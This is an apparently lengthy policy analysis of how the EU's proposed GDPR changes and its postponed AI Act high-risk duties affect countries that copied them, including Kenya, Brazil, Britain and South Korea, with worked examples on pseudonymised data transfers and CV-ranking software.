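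Enforcement had moved further from the EU model than the texts of the laws had. Yu and his co-authors rated enforcement low in Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa, and high in Germany and Spain. Cape Verde's data protection authority approved more than 1,300 international data transfers in 2022 and imposed no fines. Egypt passed a data protection law in 2020 and had still not set up its authority two years later. There are exceptions, such as Nigeria, whose data protection commission fined Meta $32.8 million in February 2025. For most companies, however, the chance of a penalty in these countries was already much smaller than in the EU.

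The copied laws also lacked a legal connection to the EU's Court of Justice, which decides what the GDPR means. Only courts in member states can refer questions to it, and its rulings do not bind courts in Kenya or Brazil. Much of European data protection law comes from those rulings. In 2014, for example, the court ruled that the 1995 directive gave people a "right to be forgotten", which let them ask search engines to remove outdated results about them. Countries that had copied the directive's wording did not automatically gain that right.

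Foreign judges and regulators can still choose to follow the EU court, but they do so unevenly. Brazil's regulator advises against cookie banners with boxes already ticked, the same position the court took in 2019. But in 2021, in a case about a television programme on a decades-old murder, Brazil's Supreme Court rejected a general right to be forgotten because it conflicted with the constitution's protection of free expression. Negri-Ribalta's team found that the right to be forgotten is one of the clearest differences between data protection laws.

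## What narrowing the GDPR would mean for countries that copied it

A weaker GDPR could still affect the data protection laws of Kenya or Brazil through adequacy decisions, because the European Commission compares a foreign law with the EU's own before it grants one. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. It is separate from the AI Omnibus, which is already in force. As of early December 2026, the EU's governments had agreed on their version of the proposal but the European Parliament had not, so the Digital Omnibus had not yet changed the GDPR.

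### What the Commission proposed

The most disputed change is to the definition of personal data. Under the GDPR's preamble, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that the holder of the data "or another person" would be reasonably likely to use. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would make the answer depend on who holds the information. Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus* quotes the proposed test as "the means reasonably likely to be used by that entity". The change matters most for pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name and someone keeps the key that links them.

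The Commission relied on *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that coded data are not always personal data for a recipient that cannot reasonably identify the people they came from. The board had the key to the codes, so it still had to inform the commenters of who would receive their comments.

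The European Data Protection Board, in which the national regulators sit, and the EU's data protection supervisor objected that the proposal went further than the court had. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), they described it as "going far beyond a technical amendment". For example, the court has held that data a firm passes on can indirectly become personal for that firm if the next recipient is able to identify people. Under the Commission's text, the abilities of a possible later recipient would not matter. The Commission also wanted the power to specify when coded data stop being personal. The regulators opposed this because it would let the Commission decide how far the GDPR reaches.

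The second change would confirm that companies may train and run AI on personal data without consent, on the ground of legitimate interests. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* identifies this change as a new Article 88c. The regulators had already accepted in December 2024 that developers can sometimes rely on this ground after weighing their interests against those of the people concerned, so the article would make an uncertain permission firmer. A related exception would allow sensitive data, such as health details, that ends up in a training set incidentally.

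Organisations could also refuse requests from people who want to see their data for purposes other than data protection, a change the German government had pushed for. In 2023 the Court of Justice had ruled the other way, holding that a patient who wanted his dental records in order to sue the dentist did not have to give a reason.

The last of the four changes concerns decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. Article 22 of the GDPR bans them unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The Commission would turn the ban into a list of permitted cases and add that a contract can justify an automated decision even where a human could have made it.

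The Commission estimated that the digital package would save businesses €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but it could not quantify the effect of the GDPR amendments. The Delors Centre points out that the Commission counted savings but not costs.

### What the Council and Parliament have done with it

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, first removed most of this. By February 2026 its draft had dropped the new definition. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, also lists the change to automated decisions and the Commission's power over coded data as deleted. In April the Council rejected the AI article in a second draft, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the matter as settled.

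Six months later the governments accepted the article after all, in the common position they announced on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Germany had wanted looser rules in some respects. In September it delayed a vote so that it could propose exempting certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR altogether (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). Observers thought the proposal had little chance.

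The Council's position on the definition of personal data is closer to the Commission's than it looks. The Council kept the existing wording but added rules on pseudonymisation, which a Council of the EU note describes as a new Article 29a. The article writes the test of "reasonably likely means" of identification into the body of the law and asks the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people. Ströbele Romero found that under the draft of 2 October, pseudonymised data could still count as non-personal for some recipients, with extra security conditions. The Council's approach would leave the detail to regulators, who are likely to be stricter than the Commission.

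Opinions differ on how much the AI article would allow. *AI* (2026), by noyb, the campaign group of the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, claims that almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful, and that the safeguards in the text merely repeat existing duties. Rudl reads the article more narrowly, saying it would keep the GDPR's ordinary legal basis and a right to object. Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real personal data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia complained that the GDPR had never before favoured one technology. Even on Rudl's reading, developers would start with a presumption in their favour.

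Two members who disagree lead the work in Parliament. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, said in July that the definition of personal data should not change (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). Aura Salla, of the conservative European People's Party, wants what she calls a real deregulation agenda. They presented a first draft on 13 July, and other members proposed more than 1,500 amendments to it. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Only then can the three institutions begin the closed negotiations (trilogues) that produce a final text. A change to the GDPR before the second half of 2027 therefore looks unlikely.

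### How adequacy works

The Commission makes adequacy decisions under Article 45 of the GDPR, usually at a country's request. It examines the country's law and practice, including the independence of its regulator, people's access to courts, and the conditions under which police and intelligence agencies can obtain data. Under a 2015 judgment in a case that Schrems brought, the country must ensure protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU, but it may do so by different means.

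The Commission drafts the decision and asks the European Data Protection Board for a non-binding opinion. A committee of member states then votes, and a large enough majority can block the draft. Once the decision is in force, the Commission must monitor the country and review the decision at least every four years. It can suspend or repeal a decision, but it has never withdrawn one because a country's standards fell. The Court of Justice, by contrast, annulled two successive arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, chiefly because of American surveillance law.

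Exporters who send data to a country without an EU adequacy decision mostly rely on the Commission's contract clauses, and since 2020 they have also had to check whether the recipient country's laws would undermine those clauses. A European client can avoid this work by choosing a supplier in a country that has a decision. The New Economics Foundation and University College London estimated in 2020 that losing adequacy would cost British firms between £1 billion and £1.6 billion, mostly for this kind of compliance work.

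Several countries outside Europe that drew on European law hold EU adequacy decisions: Argentina since 2003, Israel since 2011, Uruguay since 2012, Japan since 2019 and South Korea since 2021. Brazil obtained one in January 2026, two months after the Commission proposed to narrow the GDPR, and recognised the EU's protection as adequate in return. Kenya opened formal talks in 2024. Chile's government hopes its new law, due to take effect on 1 December 2026, will qualify the country for a decision.

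These decisions allow a country's law to differ from the GDPR more than the phrase "essentially equivalent" suggests. Argentina's law of 2000 does not require anyone to report data breaches, yet the Commission confirmed its decision on Argentina in January 2024. Brazil gives people the right to a review of automated decisions, but in 2019 its president vetoed a clause that would have required a human reviewer. Japan got its decision by adopting supplementary rules that apply only to data from Europe, so its companies may handle Japanese customers' data under less strict rules.

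### One file in three cities

Suppose a retailer in Lisbon sends the same file to analytics firms in Nairobi, São Paulo and Warsaw. It contains the purchases of 200,000 customers, with a random code in place of each name, and the retailer keeps the list that links codes to names. Each firm wants the file for its own forecasting product and decides for itself how to use the data.

Kenya's Act covers people who can be identified "directly or indirectly", including by an identification number. It describes pseudonymised data as personal data that someone could attribute to a person with separately kept information, and does not specify who must hold that information. The Nairobi firm should therefore assume that the whole Act applies. Brazil's law is less clear. It excludes anonymised data unless someone can reverse the process with their own means or with reasonable effort, which gives the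 São Paulo firm an argument that the file is anonymous in its hands. But the law also describes coding as reversible by a controller with a separate key, so a cautious firm would comply until the regulator or a court accepted the argument.

| Firm | Is the file personal data for the firm? | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nairobi | Probably yes | Have a lawful ground, answer access requests, report serious breaches within 72 hours, and use safeguards before sending the file abroad |
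| São Paulo | Arguable either way | Similar duties if it is, with three working days to report a serious breach |
| Warsaw, under the GDPR today | Not if the firm cannot reasonably identify anyone, though its regulator may dispute that | All GDPR duties if the regulator is right |
| Warsaw, under the Commission's proposal | No, on the same condition, which the law itself would now state | Nothing under the GDPR unless it becomes able to identify people |

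The Warsaw firm already has a good argument under the *SRB* judgment, so the proposal would mainly remove the uncertainty. The Council's version would fall somewhere between the last two rows, depending on what the European Data Protection Board says about coding. The retailer's duties would barely change because it holds the key, so the file is personal data for it under every version.

It is less clear whether the retailer would still need a safeguard to send the file to Nairobi. The file is personal data when it leaves Lisbon, so the transfer rules should apply. Lawyers could argue that the recipient gets no personal data, and the proposal would strengthen that argument. If the argument succeeded, an adequacy decision would be worth less to Kenya, because Kenyan firms could receive coded data from Europe without one.

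The assumption that a firm cannot link records to people is often unreliable. In 2015 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people and found that knowing the place and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of them. A firm in Nairobi that also bought a marketing database with locations might identify many of the Lisbon customers. Kenya's broad definition protects them before that happens. Under the Commission's text, protection would begin when the firm acquired a means of identifying them that it was reasonably likely to use, and a regulator would have to find out that it had done so.

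### How far Britain fell

The United Kingdom is the best evidence of how much a country can loosen its law and keep its EU adequacy status. It kept the GDPR almost word for word when it left the EU, then amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025. For purposes such as preventing crime or protecting children, organisations no longer have to weigh their interests against those of the person whose data they use. Companies may make automated decisions on most legal grounds as long as people can contest them and ask for human intervention, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data. Someone who asks for their data is entitled only to what a "reasonable and proportionate" search finds. Ministers may approve data transfers to countries whose protection is "not materially lower" than Britain's.

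On 19 December 2025 the Commission renewed Britain's adequacy status until December 2031. The European Data Protection Board had asked it to monitor several of Britain's changes to its data protection law, but did not oppose the renewal. Two of the British changes, on automated decisions and access requests, resemble what the Commission had proposed for the EU a month earlier, so it would have been awkward for the Commission to penalise Britain for them.

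In 2023 the previous British government introduced a bill that would have made the definition of personal data depend on the means available to the holder and likely recipients. The bill lapsed before the 2024 election, and the new government left the clause out of its own bill. Lawyers and a House of Lords committee had warned about the risk to adequacy, and the government probably had that in mind. If so, Britain kept a broad definition partly to satisfy the EU, before the Commission proposed narrowing the EU's definition.

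Kenya cannot assume it would get the same treatment. Britain started from the EU's own text, has an established regulator and is bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. It is also one of the EU's largest trading partners, so a refusal would have hurt European firms too. A country applying for the first time has less leverage, and the Commission will look at its enforcement record. Still, the Argentine and Brazilian decisions suggest that the Commission gives latitude to countries other than Britain.

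### What a lower EU standard would do abroad

Countries with stricter laws would not lose adequacy, because the test only sets a minimum level of protection. That minimum might not fall as far as the GDPR's protections, because the Court of Justice interprets it in light of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees the protection of personal data and people's right to access data about them. The Delors Centre expects legal challenges to the Omnibus on such grounds. A country that weakened its law to match a narrower GDPR could find that the court had since restored the old standard.

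Some governments would lose a reason to keep strict laws, but that reason is weaker than it seems. A Kenyan finance minister who tolerated the Data Protection Act for the sake of European business could ask why Kenya's definition of personal data should be broader than the EU's. But Britain, Brazil and Argentina already show that a country can fall short of the GDPR in several places and still qualify for an EU adequacy decision, so the Omnibus would give a well-advised government little freedom it did not already have. Its effect is more likely to be political. Local companies could cite the EU's changes to support cuts they already wanted, and defenders of the law could no longer say that the EU requires it.

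Firms in stricter countries would face extra costs, but not evenly. The Nairobi firm in the example would have duties that its Warsaw competitor no longer had, although Kenya's low fines and weak enforcement limit what those duties cost in practice. The unevenness is clearer in AI training. An Indian developer cannot rely on legitimate interests, so it would normally need its customers' consent to train on their records, while a European developer would not. For posts that people have made public themselves, the European developer would face the stricter rules, because the GDPR applies to those posts and India's Act does not.

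Foreign regulators also borrow European guidance, which could stop matching their own laws if the GDPR is narrowed. The European Data Protection Board is still finalising its guidelines on pseudonymisation, which it published in draft in January 2025. If the GDPR changes first, the final guidelines will explain a law that differs from Kenya's and Brazil's. Older judgments of the Court of Justice would still fit those countries' texts, but the Court would issue no new ones on the old wording. The Kenyan data commissioner would have to decide for herself whose means of identifying a person count when judging whether data is personal.

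### Reactions so far

When drafts of the Omnibus leaked, Jahangir (2025) predicted ripple effects around the world in *EU Set the Global Standard on Privacy and AI*. A year later, no country that copied the GDPR is known to have amended its data protection law because of the proposal. Statements by these countries' regulators are poorly documented abroad, so some may have commented unnoticed. The EU's text is still unsettled, so a legislature that wanted to follow would have nothing definite to copy.

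Some of the countries had moved in a similar direction before the Commission made its proposal. South Korea has let companies use pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research and archiving since 2020. In February 2025 Japan's regulator proposed to waive consent for some AI development, treating it as a kind of statistical work. Both governments acted independently of the Commission but shared its aim of giving companies more data for AI. That aim could lead them to weaken data protections further, whatever Parliament decides in February.

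## What the EU postponed in its AI Act, and who had copied it

The EU is still negotiating its changes to the GDPR, but its changes to the AI Act are already law. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021 with rules that get stricter as the risk rises. The member states and Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

An AI system can count as high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit, education and law enforcement, or under Annex I, which lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. Annex I covers AI that is itself such a product or a safety component of one. Most duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, with lighter ones for the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the AI Omnibus, kept this structure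 and mainly changed the dates.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
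| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Two new bans on sexual material | None | 2 December 2026 |

### What else the AI Omnibus changed

The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start soon after it confirmed that technical standards were ready, and no later than the two new dates. Parliament and the Council kept the dates and dropped the link to standards. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) points out that the duties will now start whether or not the standards exist. They also cannot start earlier if the standards are ready early.

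The delay also gives companies 16 more months to put Annex III products on the market under an exemption. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the start date, the EU lets it keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design.

The regulation softened the duty on AI literacy, narrowed the term "safety component", and took machinery out of the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. In other product sectors, it can lift individual AI Act duties where the sector's own law protects people at least as well. Small and medium-sized firms may run a simpler quality management system, and firms with fewer than 750 employees may file simpler technical documents. More companies may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find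 and correct bias.

Parliament and the Council rejected some of the Commission's proposals. According to Paul, Weiss, they kept an AI literacy duty for firms and a simplified duty to register systems that fall under Annex III but that the provider has judged not to be high-risk.

The new bans cover AI that generates child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. They apply to tools built to do this and to general tools that foreseeably produce such material because their makers have not taken reasonable precautions. Users break the law only if they use a system to generate such material.

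The rules for general-purpose models did not change. Developers must document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The regulation gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, sole supervision of many systems built by the developer of the underlying model.

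### Software that ranks job applicants

Software that reads CVs and ranks applicants for a vacancy is covered by Annex III, which lists recruitment. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. Ranking applicants by their personal qualities is profiling, so this software can't use the exemption. Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission's draft guidelines would leave out some purely administrative recruitment tools, which might include software that only books interviews.

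From 2 December 2027 the software company and the employers who use its product will have these duties:

| Duty | What it means for the ranking software |
|---|---|
| Risk management | The company looks for harms, such as ranking older applicants lower, and reduces them for as long as it sells the product |
| Data quality | It uses relevant, representative training data and checks them for bias |
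| Records | It keeps a technical file and builds in automatic logs |
| Human oversight | It designs the software so that a recruiter can understand and override a ranking |
| Accuracy and security | It tests the software and states its accuracy in the instructions |
| Approval | It assesses its own compliance, adds the CE mark and registers the product in an EU database |
| Employer's use | The employer follows the instructions, assigns a trained person to oversee the software, keeps the logs for at least six months and tells applicants that it uses the software |

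Breaking these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act requires an outside inspector for biometric systems and some regulated products but not for recruitment software, so the company doesn't need one.

Some rules already apply. Since February 2025 the software may not infer applicants' emotions from their faces or voices, and since August 2026 a chatbot that interviews applicants must make clear that it is a machine. The GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions apply too. But a version that goes on sale in November 2027 can stay on sale without meeting the duties in the table until its maker significantly changes the design. For software that developers retrain often, how long this exemption lasts will depend largely on whether retraining counts as such a change.

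The Act applies equally to a company in Nairobi that sells the software in Europe. It can also apply when only the output reaches Europe, for example when a Kenyan recruitment agency ranks candidates for an employer in Lisbon. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, shows that the EU kept the clause letting member states set stricter protections for workers when employers use AI.

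### How the standards work and why they are late

The duties in the table are general. The Act does not specify how many CVs make a training set representative, or how large a difference between men's and women's rankings is too large. Harmonised standards are supposed to answer such questions. The Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and a joint committee of experts from more than 20 countries drafts the text. After a standard is published, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A firm that follows the standard can presume that it complies only after this citation. A firm that does not follow the standard has to show compliance in another way.

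The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which the committee missed. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from the standards bodies, gave August 2026 as the new deadline and forecast the first standards for the second half of that year, when the high-risk duties were due to begin. The slides attributed the delay to the novelty of the subject, the need for consensus and the many experts who had never drafted a standard.

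In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a draft standard if it passes public consultation. Any remaining comments are left for the next edition, which the committee starts preparing immediately (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They adopted the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026), in July 2026, and it took effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). The rest were still in development in October 2026, including those on risk management, cybersecurity, datasets and bias, which matter most to the maker of the ranking software.

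A country that copied the duties has the same gaps to fill. Its regulator can write its own standards, which takes experts and years, or adopt an international one such as ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management. That standard covers how an organisation runs its AI work more than whether a particular product is safe. The regulator could also accept the European standards, which would spare local exporters from proving compliance twice. But it would have to wait for them, and the first editions may change quickly. Countries outside CEN and CENELEC, such as South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil, would also have little say in the content because only members can vote. Serbia and Turkey are members.

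### Delay or retreat

The EU said it postponed the rules because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, and the chronology fits that explanation. Two months before the Commission proposed the postponement, the standards bodies had told governments' representatives in the Council to expect the standards late. The high-risk requirements remain largely intact, and the law firm Paul, Weiss advises companies to treat the package as a modest delay and clarification.

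Late standards cannot explain the relief for mid-sized firms or the lighter literacy duty. American officials and European companies had also been pressing for simpler rules, and European banks welcomed the delay (Clancy (2026), *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the view of the policy writer Anton Leicht, who thinks the Act has faltered and that enforcing it against the leading developers is politically fragile.

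The EU's rules on general-purpose models began on time in August 2025 without standards, with a voluntary code of practice to guide developers. The Commission had still not requested standards for them by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The comparison with the high-risk rules is not quite fair, because a code is easier to agree with a few large developers than with thousands of firms in hiring, banking and health care. But the Commission was responsible for some of the delay to the high-risk rules. The Act allowed it to write its own technical specifications if the standards were late, and the guidelines it had promised by February 2026 on what counts as high-risk were still in draft in July.

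The companies that wanted simpler rules also help to write the standards. A non-governmental organisation complained that the Commission had failed to ensure balanced representation on the standards committee, where it said big technology companies prevail. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry in 2025. In November 2026 she found no maladministration, but *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that she asked for a more transparent process. The complaint concerns companies' influence over the standards' content, and there is no evidence that companies deliberately delayed them.

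Late standards probably caused the postponement, and pressure for simpler rules probably produced most of the other relief. Haggard and McKinney (2026), in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, write that Europe and the United States both "stepped back" in 2026, but they also attribute the EU's delay to unready standards. A second postponement in 2027, with the standards finished, would be much stronger evidence of a retreat.

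### How much copying there was

Few countries copied the AI Act. Before the postponement, CEPA, a Washington think tank, looked for similar laws and found only Canada and Brazil drafting them. It also singled out Peru, though, which had two AI laws and 17 bills that echoed the EU's approach. But Canada's bill had lapsed in January 2025, when its parliament was suspended. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand chose lighter approaches. By contrast, Greenleaf estimated that the GDPR had noticeably influenced up to 67 countries outside Europe, although that was five years after it took effect.

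CEPA's count is out of date because Vietnam has since passed an AI law, but the reasons CEPA gives for the low number are still useful. The Act combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a text that even EU lawyers find hard to follow, and companies must pay for compliance before they can sell anything. Many governments also expect more benefit than harm from AI. These reasons all applied before the EU postponed anything, so the delay did not cause the small number of copies.

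Schwab and her co-authors examined 20 jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the EU, France, Germany, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. They recorded each jurisdiction's provisions on general-purpose AI as of 30 July 2026 in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three areas. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

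The study shows that governments have seldom turned the shared ideas into obligations. More may do so, because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers in the sample. The study does not measure copying directly, since two governments can adopt similar provisions independently. It also provides little evidence about the postponed duties, because it covers general-purpose AI, whose rules the EU did not change.

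Whether a country borrowed the EU's vocabulary or its duties depends on who must do what under its law, by when, and what happens if they do not. A statute may divide AI into risk levels and require "transparency" without obliging the maker of ranking software to do anything before selling it. South Korea's act, for example, uses the EU's terms, but CEPA notes that it does not require outside audits. The EU's postponement changes little for a country that borrowed only the words, but a country that also borrowed the duties may have to enforce them before the EU does.

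Companies can also spread the Act's requirements, but probably less than they spread the GDPR's. Schwab and her co-authors report one argument that the GDPR made firms rebuild how they stored and handled data, and that a second, weaker system was then not worth running. But an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra documents only for European customers. General-purpose models may be the main exception, because many safety measures in the EU's code of practice change the model itself.

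European customers also pass requirements on through contracts. In *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, Okoro and Radeljić (2026) examined South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. They expect European clients to ask African suppliers for evidence about data quality, testing and human oversight, even where the Act may not apply to the suppliers. They still give August 2026 as the start of important high-risk requirements, so a supplier that relied on their timetable would prepare more than a year early. This would be expensive for a small firm but would protect applicants sooner.

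### Countries that have to follow

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) and in return adopt its market rules. An EU regulation binds them only after a joint committee adds it to the EEA agreement. Norway's government published a draft AI law in June 2025 and hoped to bring it into force in late summer 2026, about when the EU's high-risk duties were due. The EU marked the AI Omnibus as relevant to the EEA, so the three states will probably adopt the new dates along with the Act. If Norway kept the old dates, its firms would have duties that their Swedish competitors did not yet have.

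Candidates for EU membership must bring their law into line by the day they join, and the AI Act sets no earlier deadline for them. Montenegro hopes to join in 2028, after the duties for hiring software begin and perhaps before those for medical devices. Under the old timetable, it could have watched member states apply the hiring rules for well over a year before joining. The postponement spares candidates some work but leaves them less experience to learn from. A candidate that had already copied the 2024 text would need to amend it, or its companies would face the duties before anyone in the EU did. Ukraine avoided this problem because its government decided in 2024 to begin with voluntary measures and legislate later.

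### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, which drew up the data protection treaty Convention 108, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its signatories include the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and Switzerland. The United States signed under President Biden. Signing does not oblige a country to change its law. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including three members of the Council of Europe, and then binds only those that have ratified it.

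The EU cannot postpone or narrow the treaty on its own, so countries that no longer want to depend on Brussels could base their rules on it instead. Switzerland has chosen this route. According to CEPA, the country rejected an equivalent of the AI Act and will put the treaty into effect through targeted changes to existing laws.

However, the convention protects people much less than the AI Act does. It requires countries to assess and reduce risks to human rights and to give people a remedy when AI seriously harms those rights, but it sets no technical requirements, fines or starting dates for particular products. It applies fully to public authorities, while each country may choose how to address the risks from private companies. A country could therefore ratify the convention without requiring companies that make applicant-ranking software to test it for bias before selling it. The EU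 itself plans to meet its obligations under the convention mainly through the AI Act.

Eleven countries outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate the treaty. Schwab and her co-authors note that five were Latin American and none were African, and that Cameroon and Ghana became observers only in 2025, after the text was final. South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil took no part either. Countries that did not help negotiate the treaty can join only by invitation, once it is in force.

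## South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea borrowed from the EU's high-risk rules and put its own version into force first. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, while the EU was still debating whether to postpone those rules. Financial News' *As the 'AI Basic Act' Becomes the First in the World* (2026), an editorial in a Korean business daily, was generous in saying the country would be the first to put a comprehensive AI law into full operation. The EU's bans and its rules for general-purpose models had applied since 2025, and South Korea's science ministry had suspended fines and most investigations for at least a year. The ministry announced the suspension of fines in September 2025, ten weeks before the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

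### What the Act took from the EU and what it left out

The National Assembly passed the Act, which combined 19 bills, on 26 December 2024, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Asia Economy's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"... 65 Experts Unite* describes the Act as modelled on the EU's AI Act, especially in its treatment of high-risk AI. A ministry official told the newspaper that the government had decided to enact the law first and supplement it later because AI was developing so quickly. This approach resembles Miller's cost-saving transplant.

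The main borrowed category is "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in a listed area. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, lists ten areas, including health care, transport, hiring and lending, and school assessment. The government can add others by decree but has not done so. To decide whether a system in a listed area is high-impact, the company must also weigh how severe and frequent the risks are. If it is unsure, it can ask the ministry, which normally has 30 days to answer.

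| | EU's AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring and several others | None |
| Sensitive uses | Detailed duties on data, accuracy, records and oversight | Five general duties |
| Check before sale | The company assesses its compliance, and some products need an outside inspector | The company decides whether its system is high-impact |
| Highest fine for breaking the duties on sensitive uses | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
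| Start for hiring software | 2 December 2027 | 22 January 2026, with no fines until at least January 2027 |

The transparency duties in Article 31 are the part of the Act that most companies will encounter. A company that offers high-impact or generative AI must tell users in advance that the service runs on AI. It must also label generative AI output, and the label must be obvious when a fake image, video or voice could pass for real. According to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, an on-screen notice may be enough inside a chatbot or game, but content that users can download or share needs clearer labelling.

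The Act places separate safety duties on developers of the largest models, who must identify, assess and reduce risks and keep monitoring them. According to Yoon (2026), these duties apply only to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, use state-of-the-art technology, and could gravely affect basic rights. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's.

A foreign company without an office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it has at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in total annual revenue, 10 billion won in AI revenue, or a million daily Korean users. Smaller companies are usually exempt, but the ministry can require a company to appoint a representative if it has fined that company for ignoring an order.

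South Korea did not copy the EU's bans, which cover practices such as police use of live facial recognition in public places (Future of Privacy Forum, *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table*, 2025). The official list of the Korean Act's articles, published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), includes none on prohibited practices. The Act also has no equivalent of the CE mark or the EU database, and it does not rely on European technical standards. The EU's postponement therefore had no legal effect in South Korea, and delays to European standards could not leave Korean firms unable to comply with Korean law.

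But South Korea has had trouble setting its own criteria. The ministry began revising its guidelines on high-impact AI eight months after the duties took effect. It aims to finish in January 2027, or by June at the latest, according to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun (2026).

### Software that ranks job applicants

Since hiring is a listed area, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must check before selling it whether the product is high-impact. The answer may depend on how recruiters use the rankings. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, said at a seminar reported by Kim Dong-won (2026) that when staff merely consult an AI score, someone has to establish how much the score influenced the result, and that the Act needs a clearer test for this.

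If the software is high-impact, the company has to do the following:

- tell users in advance that the product runs on AI;
- write and operate a risk management plan;
- be ready to explain the main criteria behind a ranking and give an overview of the training data;
- set up measures to protect users;
- name a person to supervise the system;
- keep records of all this for five years and publish the main points on its website, apart from trade secrets.

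Under the Act, the company must also make an effort to assess the effect on basic rights beforehand, though the assessment itself is not strictly required. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses hiring as its example and describes an assessment that would record sex discrimination against job seekers. The Act sets no standard for the accuracy of a ranking or the quality of the training data, both of which the EU's duties cover.

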